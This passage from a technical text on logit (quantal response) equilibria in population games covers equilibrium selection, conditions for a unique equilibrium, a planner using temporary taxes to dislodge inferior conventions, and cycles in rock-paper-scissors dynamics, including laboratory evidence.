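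There is also only one equilibrium above one half. In that range the log-odds curve bends upwards and λg(x) is a straight line that starts above it, so the two cross exactly once. In a coordination game, x = 1 is the only Nash equilibrium this crossing can approach as λ grows. The principal branch therefore always leads to the standard that is better when users are evenly split. If standard 1 has an advantage of 0.1, its share on the principal branch is 55% at λ = 1, 81% at λ = 2 and 95% at λ = 3.

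The convention game with equal standards is one of the rare exceptions to Zhang's result, because its path splits at λ = 2 and neither standard is favored. If one standard has any advantage, however small, the path leads to that standard.

The selected equilibrium may not be the best one for the population. Suppose taking part in a shared project pays 3x, where x is the share of people who take part, and working alone always pays 2. Everyone earns 3 if everyone takes part, but the project pays only 1.5 at an even split, so the principal branch leads to everyone working alone and earning 2. Game theorists call this equilibrium *risk-dominant*. In a game with one population and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against an even split.

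When two different groups interact, the principal branch can miss the risk-dominant equilibrium as well. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, prove this. For example, suppose that buyers and sellers choose between two payment systems and earn nothing unless they use the same one:

| | Both use system 1 | Both use system 2 |
|---|---|---|
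| Payoff to the seller | 10 | 5 |
| Payoff to the buyer | 2 | 4.2 |

With two groups, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two groups' losses from deviating alone is larger. That is system 2, where the product is 5 × 4.2 = 21, compared with 10 × 2 = 20 for system 1. But if both groups have the same λ, the principal branch leads to system 1. Sellers gain more from their preferred system than buyers do from theirs, so sellers respond more strongly when λ is low. At λ = 0.3, 68% of sellers use system 1, which is just enough to make buyers indifferent. At higher λ, most buyers use system 1 too.

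Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, ask how much of this depends on the logit formula. They consider every noisy choice rule that is the same for both players, responds only to payoff differences and ignores the names of the actions. For some payoffs, all these rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium. The payment example falls outside those cases, so their result does not apply to it. Zhang and Hofbauer also study a rule with logarithmic noise, which selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the payoffs. In the payment example this is again system 1, with a sum of 4.58 against 4.29.

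With more players or actions, the path can bend backwards, so that λ falls along part of it. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) extends the logarithmic rule to any number of players and actions. Because the path can bend, it follows the whole connected set of equilibria that contains uniform random choice instead of assuming one equilibrium for each λ.

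The principal branch is a suitable prediction for a new population whose members choose almost at random at first and become more precise with experience, but not for one that already has a convention, because its history may have led it to a different branch. Romero's groups with a cost of 0.5 would all have the same principal branch, yet they behaved very differently. Chance can also move a finite population from one convention to another, as a later section explains. How often this happens depends on people's attitudes to risk, according to *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026).

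### Dislodging an inferior convention

If an inferior convention survives only when λ is high, a planner could remove it by temporarily lowering λ. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) develops this proposal for technologies that people keep using because others do, such as fossil-fuel cars and the energy-intensive computation that secures Bitcoin.

In their main model, a share x of investment goes to a wasteful technology, which pays x − γ, and the rest goes to an efficient one, which pays 1 − x. The cost γ lies between 0 and 1. The wasteful technology's advantage is 2x − 1 − γ, so this is the convention game with a cost on one side. The equilibrium with most investment in the wasteful technology does not exist below a critical λ, which is always above 2. A larger γ raises this critical value, so a smaller fall in λ is enough to eliminate the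 equilibrium.

The planner lowers λ to just below the critical value, waits for the population to settle, and then lets λ return to its old level. In the example Leonardos and colleagues illustrate, the wasteful technology's share drops from 69% to 15% at the critical point, where γ is about 0.04 and λ is about 2.3. The efficient technology then takes over almost completely as λ rises. Most people still use the wasteful technology when the jump begins, so the planner does not need to persuade a majority first.

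The planner can lower λ by taxing all payoffs at the same rate. Taxing every payoff at rate *t* has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by 1 − t. In the example above, where standard 1 is better by 0.1 and λ = 4, a tax of about 32% would push λ below 2.74. Leonardos and colleagues see two advantages. The tax treats both technologies alike, whereas policies that favour one side are often hard to sustain, and it is temporary, with the benefit remaining after the tax is removed.

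However, with the same numbers, a subsidy of about 0.17 to users of standard 1 would also remove the inferior equilibrium, and the planner could withdraw it afterwards. The case for the tax therefore depends on how hard it is to favour one technology openly.

The tax also works only if choices are already noisy. At λ = 100, it would have to take more than 97% of all payoffs, and if people always chose the best option, no tax below 100% would have any effect. It also requires that people respond to after-tax payoffs and that the random part of their choices does not shrink with the stakes. During the transition, more people use a different standard from most others. In the example, the average payoff before tax falls from 0.94 to 0.66 just before the jump, then rises to 1.07 once λ is back at 4.

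Leonardos and colleagues prove that the method still works if payoffs are curved, as long as a technology's total value rises more than in proportion to its use. They also prove that it still works if small disturbances affect how the population adjusts. They do not test it on real people, and suggest laboratory and field experiments as a next step.

The method can only take the population to the principal branch, so it helps only if the better convention is on that branch. In the shared-project example, people who were taking part would all end up working alone after a period of noisy choice.

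*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) studies the same idea with two groups whose λ a planner can change separately. In its example, when both groups use option 1, members of the first group earn 10 and members of the second earn 2. When both use option 2, they earn 5 and 4. Both groups earn nothing if they choose differently. The second group has λ = 0.5 throughout. The first group starts with λ = 1, and only 5% of it uses option 1. The planner taxes the first group at 80%, which lowers its λ to 0.2, and then removes the tax. Afterwards, 99.7% of the first group uses option 1.

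If the second group chose more precisely, with λ above 0.69, its preference for option 2 would determine the direction of the principal branch, and the same tax would leave the first group on option 2. If both groups prefer the same option but the other gives a higher total payoff, no sequence of changes in λ can move the population from the preferred option to the other.

Some players can also lose even when the total payoff rises. In the example, the average payoff before tax across both groups rises from 7.4 to 8.7, but the second group's payoff falls from about 3.3 to 1.5. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) shows, though, that in some games a planner can make every player better off by raising and then removing a separate tax on each, and that each small step along the way can also benefit everyone.

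Yang and colleagues also consider keeping one group's choices noisy permanently. In one of their games, the two groups together earn about 1 in the best Nash equilibrium but 2 if they choose different options in one particular way. That arrangement would not last if everyone responded precisely. If the second group chooses at random while the first always takes its first option, the total is about 1.5.

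## Games with more than two actions

When people choose between two messaging apps, anyone who leaves one joins the other, so the slope of g is enough to describe the feedback. With three apps, people who leave the first can split between the other two in any proportion, and each shift can change several payoffs, so describing the feedback requires a matrix instead of a single slope.

Suppose payoffs are linear in the population state, so that the list of payoffs is

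F(x) = Wx + c.

W_ij is the rate at which the payoff of action *i* rises with the share taking action *j*, and c_i is the part of the payoff that does not depend on other people's actions. Cianfanelli and Como prove that every population game with sufficiently smooth payoffs has only one logit equilibrium when λ is low enough. For linear payoffs, Wang proves a simple bound on how low is enough.

### How low λ must be

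The proof traces how a change in the share of people choosing each action changes payoffs, and how those payoffs in turn change people's choices. It then finds the conditions under which the resulting change in shares must be smaller than the original one.

The rates at which choice probabilities respond to payoffs, given earlier as λp_i(1{i=j} − p_j), are λ times the entries of a covariance matrix. If payoffs change by v_1 to v_n, multiplying this covariance matrix by the vector v on both sides gives the variance of v_i when action *i* is drawn with probabilities p. The variance of any list of numbers is at most a quarter of its squared range. If the squares of the v_i add up to 1, the squared range is at most 2, so the variance is at most 1/2. The change in choice probabilities is therefore at most λ/2 times as long as the change in payoffs, as stated earlier. The response is this strong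 only when half the population takes one action, the other half takes another, and the payoffs of these two actions move in opposite directions.

Changes in shares add up to zero, because whoever joins one action has left another, and the logit rule responds only to differences between payoffs. Let Π be the matrix that subtracts the average from a list of numbers. Then ΠWΠ converts a change in shares into the payoff changes that affect choices, and its norm ‖ΠWΠ‖ is the largest possible ratio of the length of those payoff changes to the length of the change in shares.

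Combining the two bounds along the straight line between any two states x and y shows that the logit responses to x and y are at most (λ/2)‖ΠWΠ‖ times as far apart as x and y are. Now suppose that

λ‖ΠWΠ‖ < 2.

The responses to any two different states are then closer together than the states themselves. There is only one equilibrium, because each equilibrium is its own response, so two different equilibria would be exactly as far apart as their responses. Repeatedly replacing a state with its response converges to this equilibrium from any starting state.

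With two actions and g(x) = a + bx, moving a share ε from action 2 to action 1 is the shift (ε, −ε), which has length √2·ε. The payoff advantage changes by bε, so the payoffs change by (bε/2, −bε/2) after subtracting the average, a vector of length |b|ε/√2. The norm is the ratio of these lengths, |b|/2, so the condition that λ times the norm is less than 2 becomes λ|b| < 4. For positive feedback, this is the threshold λb < 4 found earlier. In the convention game, the condition covers every λ below 2. Two new equilibria branch off from the even split at λ = 2, so no general guarantee based on this norm can replace the constant 2 in the condition with a larger number.

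Earlier proofs used the norm of W itself and the looser limit of λ instead of λ/2. That gives λ‖W‖ < 1, which covers the convention game only up to λ = 1. Leaving out Π can weaken the guarantee by much more than this factor of two. Suppose fees from the users of standard 1 maintain a park, which gives everybody a benefit of 10 times the share using standard 1. The park adds the same amount to both payoffs, so it does not affect anyone's choice, but it raises ‖W‖ from 1 to about 14.9. The older guarantee then shrinks to λ < 0.07, while Wang's stays at λ < 2.

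The theorem also covers several groups with different values of λ. After multiplying each group's payoffs by its own λ, the norm must again be below 2, however many groups there are.

### The entropy potential

The norm measures the size of the payoff reaction but not its direction. In the road game b is −1, so the norm condition fails from λ = 4 upwards, although the game has one equilibrium at every λ. Repeated substitution, however, stops converging and starts to oscillate at a λ just over 4. In many games we can account for the direction by treating the equilibria as the local maxima and minima of a function.

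In a *potential game*, the payoff F_i(x) of each action *i* is the rate at which a single function f, called the potential, rises with x_i. *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) gives a test for this. Adding people to action *j* must have the same effect on the payoff of action *i* as adding people to action *i* has on the payoff of action *j*. For linear payoffs, this means that W is symmetric, and then f(x) = ½x·Wx + c·x. Congestion games meet this condition because drivers on two routes delay each other only on the links that the routes share. Games in which people meet in pairs and both always get the same payoff also meet it. Every game with two actions has a potential, which is the area under g from 0 to x.

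The logit equilibria of a potential game are the stationary points of

f(x) + H(x)/λ,

where H is the entropy of the population state. The proof repeats the entropy derivation of the logit rule, with one substitution. When people move from action *j* to action *i*, f changes at the rate F_i − F_j, which takes the place of the fixed difference π_i − π_j.

The person in that derivation took the payoffs as given. Here payoffs change as people switch actions, and f is usually not the average payoff. In the road game, f is 0.7x − x²/2, which peaks at the Nash share of 0.7, while the average payoff peaks at 0.35. Drivers do not try to maximise f. On a road network, f is minus the sum, over all links, of the area under the link's delay curve up to its current traffic. Maximising f + H/λ is the same as solving Fisk's minimisation problem from the section on crowding.

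Some stationary points are not peaks. In the convention game at λ = 3, the function has peaks of height 0.519 at shares of 7.1% and 92.9%, and a valley of height 0.481 at the even split.

There can be only one stationary point if the function curves downwards in every direction. Entropy always curves downwards, while positive feedback makes f curve upwards, so we need to know which effect is stronger. Suppose a shift v moves a total share *a* of the population, and let *s* be the combined share of the actions that gain people. The downward curvature of entropy along v is the sum of v_i²/x_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least a²/s + a²/(1 − s), which is at least 4a². The squared length of v is at most 2a², so entropy curves downwards by at least 2 for each unit of squared length.

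The curvature of f along v is v·Wv, which multiplies each action's change in share by its change in payoff and adds up the products. It is positive if the actions that people move to improve relative to those they leave. Let κ be its largest value among shifts of length 1. Then f + H/λ curves downwards everywhere, and there is one equilibrium, if

λκ < 2.

This version allows for direction. In the road game κ is −1/2, so the condition holds at every λ.

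### Three standards instead of two

Suppose people choose among three messaging apps, and the payoff from each app is the share of people who use it, so π_i = x_i. Then W is the identity matrix, κ and the norm are both 1, and both conditions guarantee a single equilibrium for λ below 2, as with two apps. *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* uses the same kind of logit model to study conformity among several options and gives conditions under which the model has more than one equilibrium. In this example, we can find all the equilibria directly.

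In equilibrium ln x_i − λx_i must be the same for all three apps. As x grows from zero, ln x − λx rises until x = 1/λ and then falls, so it takes any given value at most twice. At least two of the apps must therefore have the same share. If the remaining app has share *s*, the other two have (1 − s)/2 each, and

ln(2s/(1 − s)) = λ(3s − 1)/2.

The even split, s = 1/3, solves this at every λ. Any other solution requires

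λ = 2 ln(2s/(1 − s))/(3s − 1).

The right side is smallest at a share of about 58%, where it equals 2.746. Below λ = 2.746 the even split is the only equilibrium. The guarantee covers λ only up to 2, so its condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

Above 2.746, any of the three apps can dominate. If the other two apps have equal shares, the leading app grows to its dominant share when it starts above a tipping share and falls back to a one-third share when it starts below.

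| λ | Dominant share | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | none | none |
| 2.75 | 61.8% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 | 69.9% | 46.5% |
| 2.9 | 76.8% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 33.3% |

The tipping share reaches one third at λ = 3, and from then on the slightest lead is enough for an app to become dominant. If λ rises slowly from zero, the population stays evenly split until λ = 3, when one app's share jumps from 33% to 81%. If λ then falls slowly, that share shrinks to 58% at λ = 2.746 and then drops abruptly to a third. With two equal standards, the majority share grows continuously from 50% as λ rises past 2, instead of jumping.

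The difference arises because the feedback is strongest when an app has half the population. When an app gains a small share of the population, taken evenly from the other two, its advantage over each of them rises by 1.5 times that gain. Under the logit rule, it then attracts r = 1.5λs(1 − s) new users for each one it gained, where s is its current share of the population. At λ = 2.8, r is 0.93 when the app has a third of the population and 1.05 when it has half. An app that gets close to half can therefore keep growing, but one with a third cannot. With two apps, the even split is already at one half, so the feedback is strongest there and weakens as one app pulls ahead.

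The gap between the guaranteed threshold and the actual one widens as the number of apps grows. With ten equal apps, an equilibrium with one dominant app first appears at λ of about 4.56, and the even split stays stable until λ = 10. The guaranteed threshold remains 2 because it must hold for every c. If c makes all but two of the apps so bad that hardly anyone uses them, the remaining two form the convention game, which has several equilibria as soon as λ exceeds 2.

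### Contractive games

The road game has only one equilibrium at every λ because crowding always works against a shift. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend this property to any number of actions and groups. In a *contractive game*, when a few people switch actions, the payoffs of the actions they switch to never improve by more than those of the actions they abandon. With linear payoffs, this means that v·Wv is never positive. Hofbauer and Sandholm called these games stable, and Cianfanelli and Como note the change of name. Traffic networks are contractive if delays rise with traffic and all drivers have the same costs on the same roads.

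A contractive game has one logit equilibrium at every λ, and the proof needs no potential. Suppose x and y were both equilibria. The logit rule makes ln x_i − λF_i(x) the same for every action, and likewise for y. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by x_i − y_i and add up over all actions. The constants drop out, because the differences in shares add up to zero, and what remains is

Σ(x_i − y_i)(ln x_i − ln y_i) = λ Σ(x_i − y_i)(F_i(x) − F_i(y)).

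The left side is positive unless x and y are the same, because the logarithm is an increasing function. The right side is never positive in a contractive game, so x and y must be the same. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the result for every choice rule that comes from random disturbances with a smooth distribution, so it does not depend on the exponential formula.

Rock-paper-scissors is contractive with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. When more people play rock, paper gains exactly as much as scissors loses, and v·Wv is zero for every shift v. The even split is therefore the only equilibrium at any λ. The game has no potential, because extra rock players raise the payoff to paper while extra paper players lower the payoff to rock. The norm is √3, so the norm condition guarantees a single equilibrium only up to λ = 1.15.

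If a tie pays γ instead of 0, then v·Wv is γ times the squared length of v, and the game is not contractive for positive γ. By the curvature bound for entropy, the left side of the equation above is still at least twice the squared distance between x and y, so the game has only one logit equilibrium when λγ < 2. The same reasoning extends the condition λκ < 2 to all games with linear payoffs, with or without a potential. When γ is greater than 1, each of the three states in which everyone plays the same action is a strict Nash equilibrium, and for high enough λ the game has a logit equilibrium near each of them.

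A game can have a single equilibrium at every λ without being contractive, as in Cianfanelli and Como's example of mixed groups of drivers passing through sets of parallel roads in series. Being contractive is a strong requirement when members of one group meet members of another in random pairs. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that such a game is contractive only if it is equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses.

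### A Prisoner's Dilemma with several equilibria

Harris, McCallum and Harré (2023) found in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma can have several logit equilibria at intermediate values of λ, even though mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose two people earn 30 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting then gains 20 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting has an advantage of 1 + 19q, and a player who follows the logit rule cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 + 19q))). Solving this equation for both players at once, with the same λ, gives these probabilities of cooperating:

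| λ | Both players cooperate equally often | One player cooperates more often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.6% each | none |
| 0.5 | 13.9% each | 31.3% and 3.0% |
| 1 | 7.8% each | 25.9% and 0.3% |
| 2 | 3.5% each | 11.2% and 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.9% each | none |

In the unequal equilibria, each player's behaviour sustains the other's. At λ = 1, the player who faces an almost certain defector loses little by cooperating, and does so by mistake a quarter of the time. Against that player, cooperating would lower the other's expected payoff by about 6, so the other rarely makes the mistake. Either player can take either role, so there are two unequal equilibria and, with the equal one, three in all.

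The two additional equilibria exist only for λ between about 0.37 and 2.98. At low λ, both players choose too randomly for this mutual dependence to hold. At high λ, even the gain of 1 from defecting against a defector is enough to stop the other player from cooperating by mistake. The single equilibrium splits into three at one pitchfork bifurcation, and the three merge again at a second that faces the opposite way. Harris and colleagues call this shape a "pleated loop". They also prove that folds and cusps are the only catastrophes that can occur in logit equilibria of games with two players and two actions each.

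The double pitchfork requires fairly lopsided payoffs. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2024), in *Mathematica code for the topological analysis of Thom’s Catastrophes*, state the condition in terms of ω, the probability of cooperation by the other player that would make a player indifferent between the two actions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma no probability between 0 and 1 does this, so ω lies below 0 or above 1. The double pitchfork requires ω between −0.1 and 0, or between 1 and 1.1 if ω is defined as the probability of defection instead. In the example, 1 + 19q is zero at q = −1/19, or about −0.053, which is in the range. With the same payoffs and λ for both players, the condition means that the gain from defecting must be more than about 11 times as large against a cooperator as against a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma discussed earlier, where the two gains were 5 and 4, has only one logit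 equilibrium at every λ.

This finding seems to conflict with the result of Gavin and colleagues that a Prisoner's Dilemma has one logit equilibrium at every λ. But they study a single population, in which everybody meets members of the same crowd and faces the same share of cooperators. An equilibrium is then one share x that solves

ln(x/(1 − x)) = −λ(1 + 19x).

The left side rises with x and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution, shown in the table's middle column. A pair such as 25.9% and 0.3% requires two kinds of people who face different opponents, so it is not a state of one population.

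The unequal equilibria return if the players belong to two separate groups that meet only each other, such as buyers and sellers who can each be honest or cheat. Within one population, more cooperation makes cooperating less attractive to everybody, and this negative feedback makes the game contractive. With two groups, the same payoffs can reinforce a shift, so the game is no longer contractive. If buyers become more honest, sellers cheat more, which makes honesty relatively more attractive to buyers. Modeling such a market as a single population therefore rules out the unequal equilibria by assumption. Wang's condition for several groups guarantees a single equilibrium here only for λ below 2/9.5, or about 0.21, which is consistent with the extra equilibria appearing at λ = 0.37.

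## How the population moves over time

Whether a population reaches an equilibrium depends on how people revise their choices as well as on payoffs. In the road game at λ = 10, drivers would swing between the two roads forever if they all reconsidered at the same moment, even though the game has a logit equilibrium at 64.2%. Real drivers reconsider at different times.

### From individual revisions to the logit dynamic

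Suppose each person reconsiders their action at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and keeps it in between. The unit might be a week for a choice of route and several years for a choice of phone. When people reconsider, they apply the logit choice rule to the payoffs in the current state, without trying to forecast what others will do next.

In a short time dt, a share dt of the population reconsiders. This removes x_i dt people from action *i*. Of those who reconsider, a share L_i(λF(x)) choose action *i*, which adds L_i(λF(x)) dt. People who choose the same action again appear in both terms and cancel. The share of action *i* therefore changes at the rate

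ẋ_i = L_i(λF(x)) − x_i,

where the dot stands for the rate of change. This is the *logit dynamic*. The population stops moving when every x_i equals L_i(λF(x)), which is the definition of a logit equilibrium, so the rest points of the dynamic are exactly the logit equilibria.

The equation treats the population as a continuum. Hofbauer and Sandholm derive it from a population of N people who reconsider independently. One person's revision changes the state by (L − x)/N on average, and N revisions occur per unit of time, so the expected movement per unit of time is L − x. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the random path of a large enough population stays close to the solution of the equation over any fixed length of time.

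When drivers in the road game start evenly split at λ = 10, Road 1 attracts 88% of those who reconsider, so its share initially rises at 0.38 per unit of time. As the road fills, it attracts a smaller fraction of them, and its share approaches 64.2% without overshooting.

With two actions, a small deviation from an equilibrium changes at the proportional rate r − 1, where r = λx(1 − x)g′(x), as in the feedback multiplier. The deviation shrinks if r is below 1 and grows if r is above 1. The recovery rate, 1 − r, is the reciprocal of the multiplier, so populations that respond more strongly to a change in payoffs recover more slowly. In the road game at λ = 10, a small deviation halves in 0.21 units of time. In the convention game at λ = 1.9, where the multiplier is 20, this takes about 14 units.

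At λ = 3, the even split in the convention game has r = 1.5, and a small lead grows at the rate 0.5. If standard 1 starts with 51% of users, its share takes 3.2 units of time to reach 55% and about 9 to reach 85%. The two standards can therefore stay nearly even for a long time before one pulls ahead.

### Games in which the population settles

A population choosing between two actions always settles at an equilibrium, because its state moves along a line and cannot pass an equilibrium. With more actions the state can cycle, so convergence is guaranteed only in some games. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove convergence for three classes of games.

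In a contractive game, the population approaches the unique logit equilibrium from every starting state. The proof follows the gap

Λ(x) = (log-sum of the payoffs in state x) − [average payoff + H(x)/λ].

The log-sum is the highest value of average payoff plus H/λ that a person could achieve at the current payoffs, so Λ measures how far the population's shares fall short of that maximum. Λ is zero only at an equilibrium and falls along any path that starts elsewhere. In the road game at λ = 2, Λ is 0.519 when everyone takes road 1, 0.010 when half do and zero when 56.6% do.

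In a potential game, the entropy potential f + H/λ rises until the population is at rest. Its rate of change is

(1/λ) Σ (ln L_i − ln x_i)(L_i − x_i),

because λF_i equals ln L_i plus a constant that is the same for every action. The logarithm is an increasing function, so no term in the sum is negative, and all are zero only when x = L. The population cannot return to a state it has left, which rules out cycles. If the game has several equilibria, the starting state determines which one the population approaches.

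In a *supermodular game*, the actions have an order, such as low, medium and high effort, and a higher action becomes relatively more attractive when other people move up. Firms choosing how much to invest in a shared technology are an example. Under a mild condition that links all the actions, a population that starts ranked above another stays above it. As a result, the population converges from almost every starting state. Exceptions are possible. In the convention game at λ = 3, a population that starts at an exactly even split stays there.

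The first two results hold for every choice rule that comes from smooth random disturbances and for rules that come from a penalty on choice probabilities. The supermodular result needs random disturbances. The logit rule can be derived either way, so all three results apply to it.

### The lowest and highest values of λ

Cianfanelli and Como prove two results for every population game with smooth payoffs, including those outside these classes. When λ is low enough, the population converges exponentially fast to the same logit equilibrium from every starting state. When λ is high enough, there is a stable logit equilibrium near every strict Nash equilibrium.

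Both results hold because the logit response L barely depends on the state, so the dynamic pulls the population towards L at a rate close to 1. At low λ, people hardly react to payoffs. Near a strict Nash equilibrium at high λ, almost everyone prefers the same action by a clear margin, so a small change in the state changes few decisions. In the convention game, a one-point deviation from the majority equilibrium changes the logit response by 0.39 points at λ = 3, by 0.17 at λ = 4 and by less than 0.001 at λ = 10.

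For linear payoffs, if λ is low enough to satisfy Wang's condition from the previous section, q = λ‖ΠWΠ‖/2 < 1, then two populations following the dynamic from different starting points approach each other at a rate of at least 1 − q.

Neither theorem covers intermediate values of λ, or high values in games without a strict Nash equilibrium. In those cases the population may never settle.

### Rock-paper-scissors

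In the rock-paper-scissors game from the previous section, where the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and γ for a tie, the population can fail to settle when γ is positive. The even split is a logit equilibrium at every λ because all three actions have the same payoff there.

Let v be a small shift away from the even split. It changes payoffs in two ways. The first adds γ times the shift, because an action that gains people also meets itself more often. The second comes from wins and losses. If rock gains people, paper gains payoff and scissors loses it. This second part is perpendicular to v and √3 times as long. Near the even split, the logit rule multiplies payoff changes by λ/3, so

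v̇ = (λγ/3 − 1)v + (a perpendicular part of length λ|v|/√3).

The perpendicular part turns the shift around the even split, from rock to paper to scissors and back. One lap takes 2π√3/λ, or about 10.9/λ, units of time. The first part changes the size of the shift. It shrinks if λ is below 3/γ and grows if λ is above 3/γ, so the even split loses stability at

λ = 3/γ.

For γ = 0.5, the critical value is 6:

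| λ | Time for one lap | Change in a small deviation over one lap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | shrinks by 84% |
| 5 | 2.2 | shrinks by 30% |
| 6 | 1.8 | stays the same |
| 7 | 1.6 | grows by 30% |

Above the critical value, the deviation grows until the population settles into a loop that it repeats indefinitely. The population stays away from the edges because the logit rule always sends some people to every action. Mathematicians call a loop that attracts nearby paths a *stable limit cycle* and its emergence from a rest point a *Hopf bifurcation*. Hommes and Ochea (2012) showed in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* that stable limit cycles can arise this way in games with only three actions.

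Such cycles cannot arise with three actions under the replicator equation, in which actions spread in proportion to how far their payoffs exceed the average. In this game, the product of the three shares changes under this equation at the relative rate γ(1 − 3Σx_i²), which is negative everywhere except at the even split. The population therefore spirals out towards the edges, where almost everyone plays the same action for longer and longer periods. If γ is zero, the product stays constant and the population follows a closed loop set by its starting state. Hommes and Ochea also found that the logit dynamic can produce folds, in which a pair of equilibria appears or disappears, and that the replicator equation cannot. The three messaging apps have a fold at λ = 2.746, where the dominant and tipping shares appear together.

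If γ is greater than 1, the game also has three strict Nash equilibria, one for each action. Cianfanelli and Como simulated γ = 2, where the critical value of λ is 1.5, at three levels of choice precision. At λ = 1 the population went to the even split, and at λ = 2 it settled into a limit cycle. At λ = 5 nearly everyone ended up on one action, and the starting state determined which.

With four actions, the population's motion can become chaotic. In *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games*, Hommes and Ochea (2010) used a weighted version of the logit dynamic and found a cycle whose length doubled repeatedly as they varied the model, until the motion became chaotic.

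### When many people revise together

Cycles also appear more easily when people revise in rounds. Suppose a share α of the population reconsiders at the same moment in each round, in the game with γ = 0. In one round the deviation keeps a part 1 − α and gains a perpendicular part αλ/√3. By Pythagoras, it shrinks only if (1 − α)² + α²λ²/3 is below 1, which requires

λ² < 3(2 − α)/α.

If everyone reconsiders in every round, the even split is stable only for λ below 1.73. If a tenth of the population reconsiders in each round, it is stable up to λ = 7.5. With continuous revision it is stable at every λ, since the game is contractive. The results differ because people who revise in the same round all respond to the same state, without seeing one another's moves.

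Umezuki (2018), in *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics*, found that two kinds of cycle can coexist when play proceeds in rounds. One follows a closed curve around the equilibrium, and the other repeats every three rounds. The starting state determines which cycle the population ends up in.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested these predictions with students in 11 sessions, each with 25 three-minute periods. Eight people played together, and each earned payoffs against the average of the others. Participants chose by clicking on a triangle that represented every mixture of the three actions, with colours showing how much each mixture would earn at that moment.

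The experiment used two main payoff tables. Each entry is the payoff to the row action in points:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable game: rock | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Unstable game: paper | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| Unstable game: scissors | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| Stable game: rock | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| Stable game: paper | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| Stable game: scissors | 24 | 96 | 36 |

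Both games have the same Nash equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, and an average payoff of 48. A tie pays nearly as much as a win in the unstable game (γ = 2/3 in the game above) and nearly as little as a loss in the stable game (γ = −2/3). Cason and colleagues calculated that the logit equilibrium of the unstable game loses stability at λ ≈ 0.18 per point, where an action that pays ten points more than another is about six times as likely to be chosen. The logit equilibrium of the stable game is stable at every λ.

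The experiment varied how fast people could adjust. In one condition, a click took effect at once. In another, the player's mixture moved gradually towards the clicked point, taking ten seconds to go from one pure action to another. Two other conditions used nine-second rounds, one with mixtures and one without. A third payoff table reversed which actions beat which, so its cycles should have run the other way.

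To count cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the Nash equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recorded how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. In the unstable game, groups cycled in the predicted direction under all four conditions, and reversing the table reversed the direction. With gradual adjustment, they completed about ten laps in a typical period. Groups also cycled in the stable game when play was continuous. With instant adjustment, they averaged 24.1 crossings per period in the predicted direction and 5.8 in the other. When the stable game was played in rounds, groups moved in no clear direction. Two earlier experiments, both played in rounds, had reported no cycles. One matched people in random pairs, and the other matched each person with everyone else in the group.

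The cycles also affected average play and payoffs. Under exact best response, the unstable game would approach a triangular loop whose time average differs from the Nash equilibrium, and observed averages moved in that direction:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48.0 |
| Average over the best-response loop | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
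| Stable game, gradual adjustment | 24% | 27% | 50% | 48.0 |
| Unstable game, gradual adjustment | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant adjustment | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |

The size of the cycles is the best evidence of how noisy people's choices were. If people had played exact best responses, the average squared distance from the Nash equilibrium would have approached 0.187 in the unstable game. The observed distance was significantly smaller in every condition. Cason and colleagues found this consistent with the logit dynamic at low values of λ, such as 0.2 to 0.5 per point, though they did not estimate λ from individual choices.

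The logit dynamic fits the stable game less well. It predicts that the cycles die out at any λ. The observed cycles shrank over the periods, but the groups remained about 0.10 from the Nash equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps too large for the continuous equation to hold. Group size is another likely reason. When one of eight people switches from pure rock to pure paper, the group's average moves by 0.18, so chance could keep pushing a small group away from an equilibrium that a large population would reach.

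### When choices change a resource

In many settings, today's choices change tomorrow's payoffs. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, studies a population that shares a resource such as a pasture or a fishery. A share x of people cooperate by using it sparingly, and the rest defect by using it heavily. The stock n runs from 0, when the resource has collapsed, to 1. In his numerical example, the payoff advantage of cooperating is

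g(x, n) = 2x − 0.5 + 0.25n − 2.25xn.

When the resource is full, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever others do. When it has collapsed, cooperating gives a higher payoff if over a quarter of people cooperate. The resource grows if more than 55.6% of people cooperate and shrinks if fewer do, because defectors damage it faster than cooperators repair it. People follow the logit dynamic and respond only to current payoffs.

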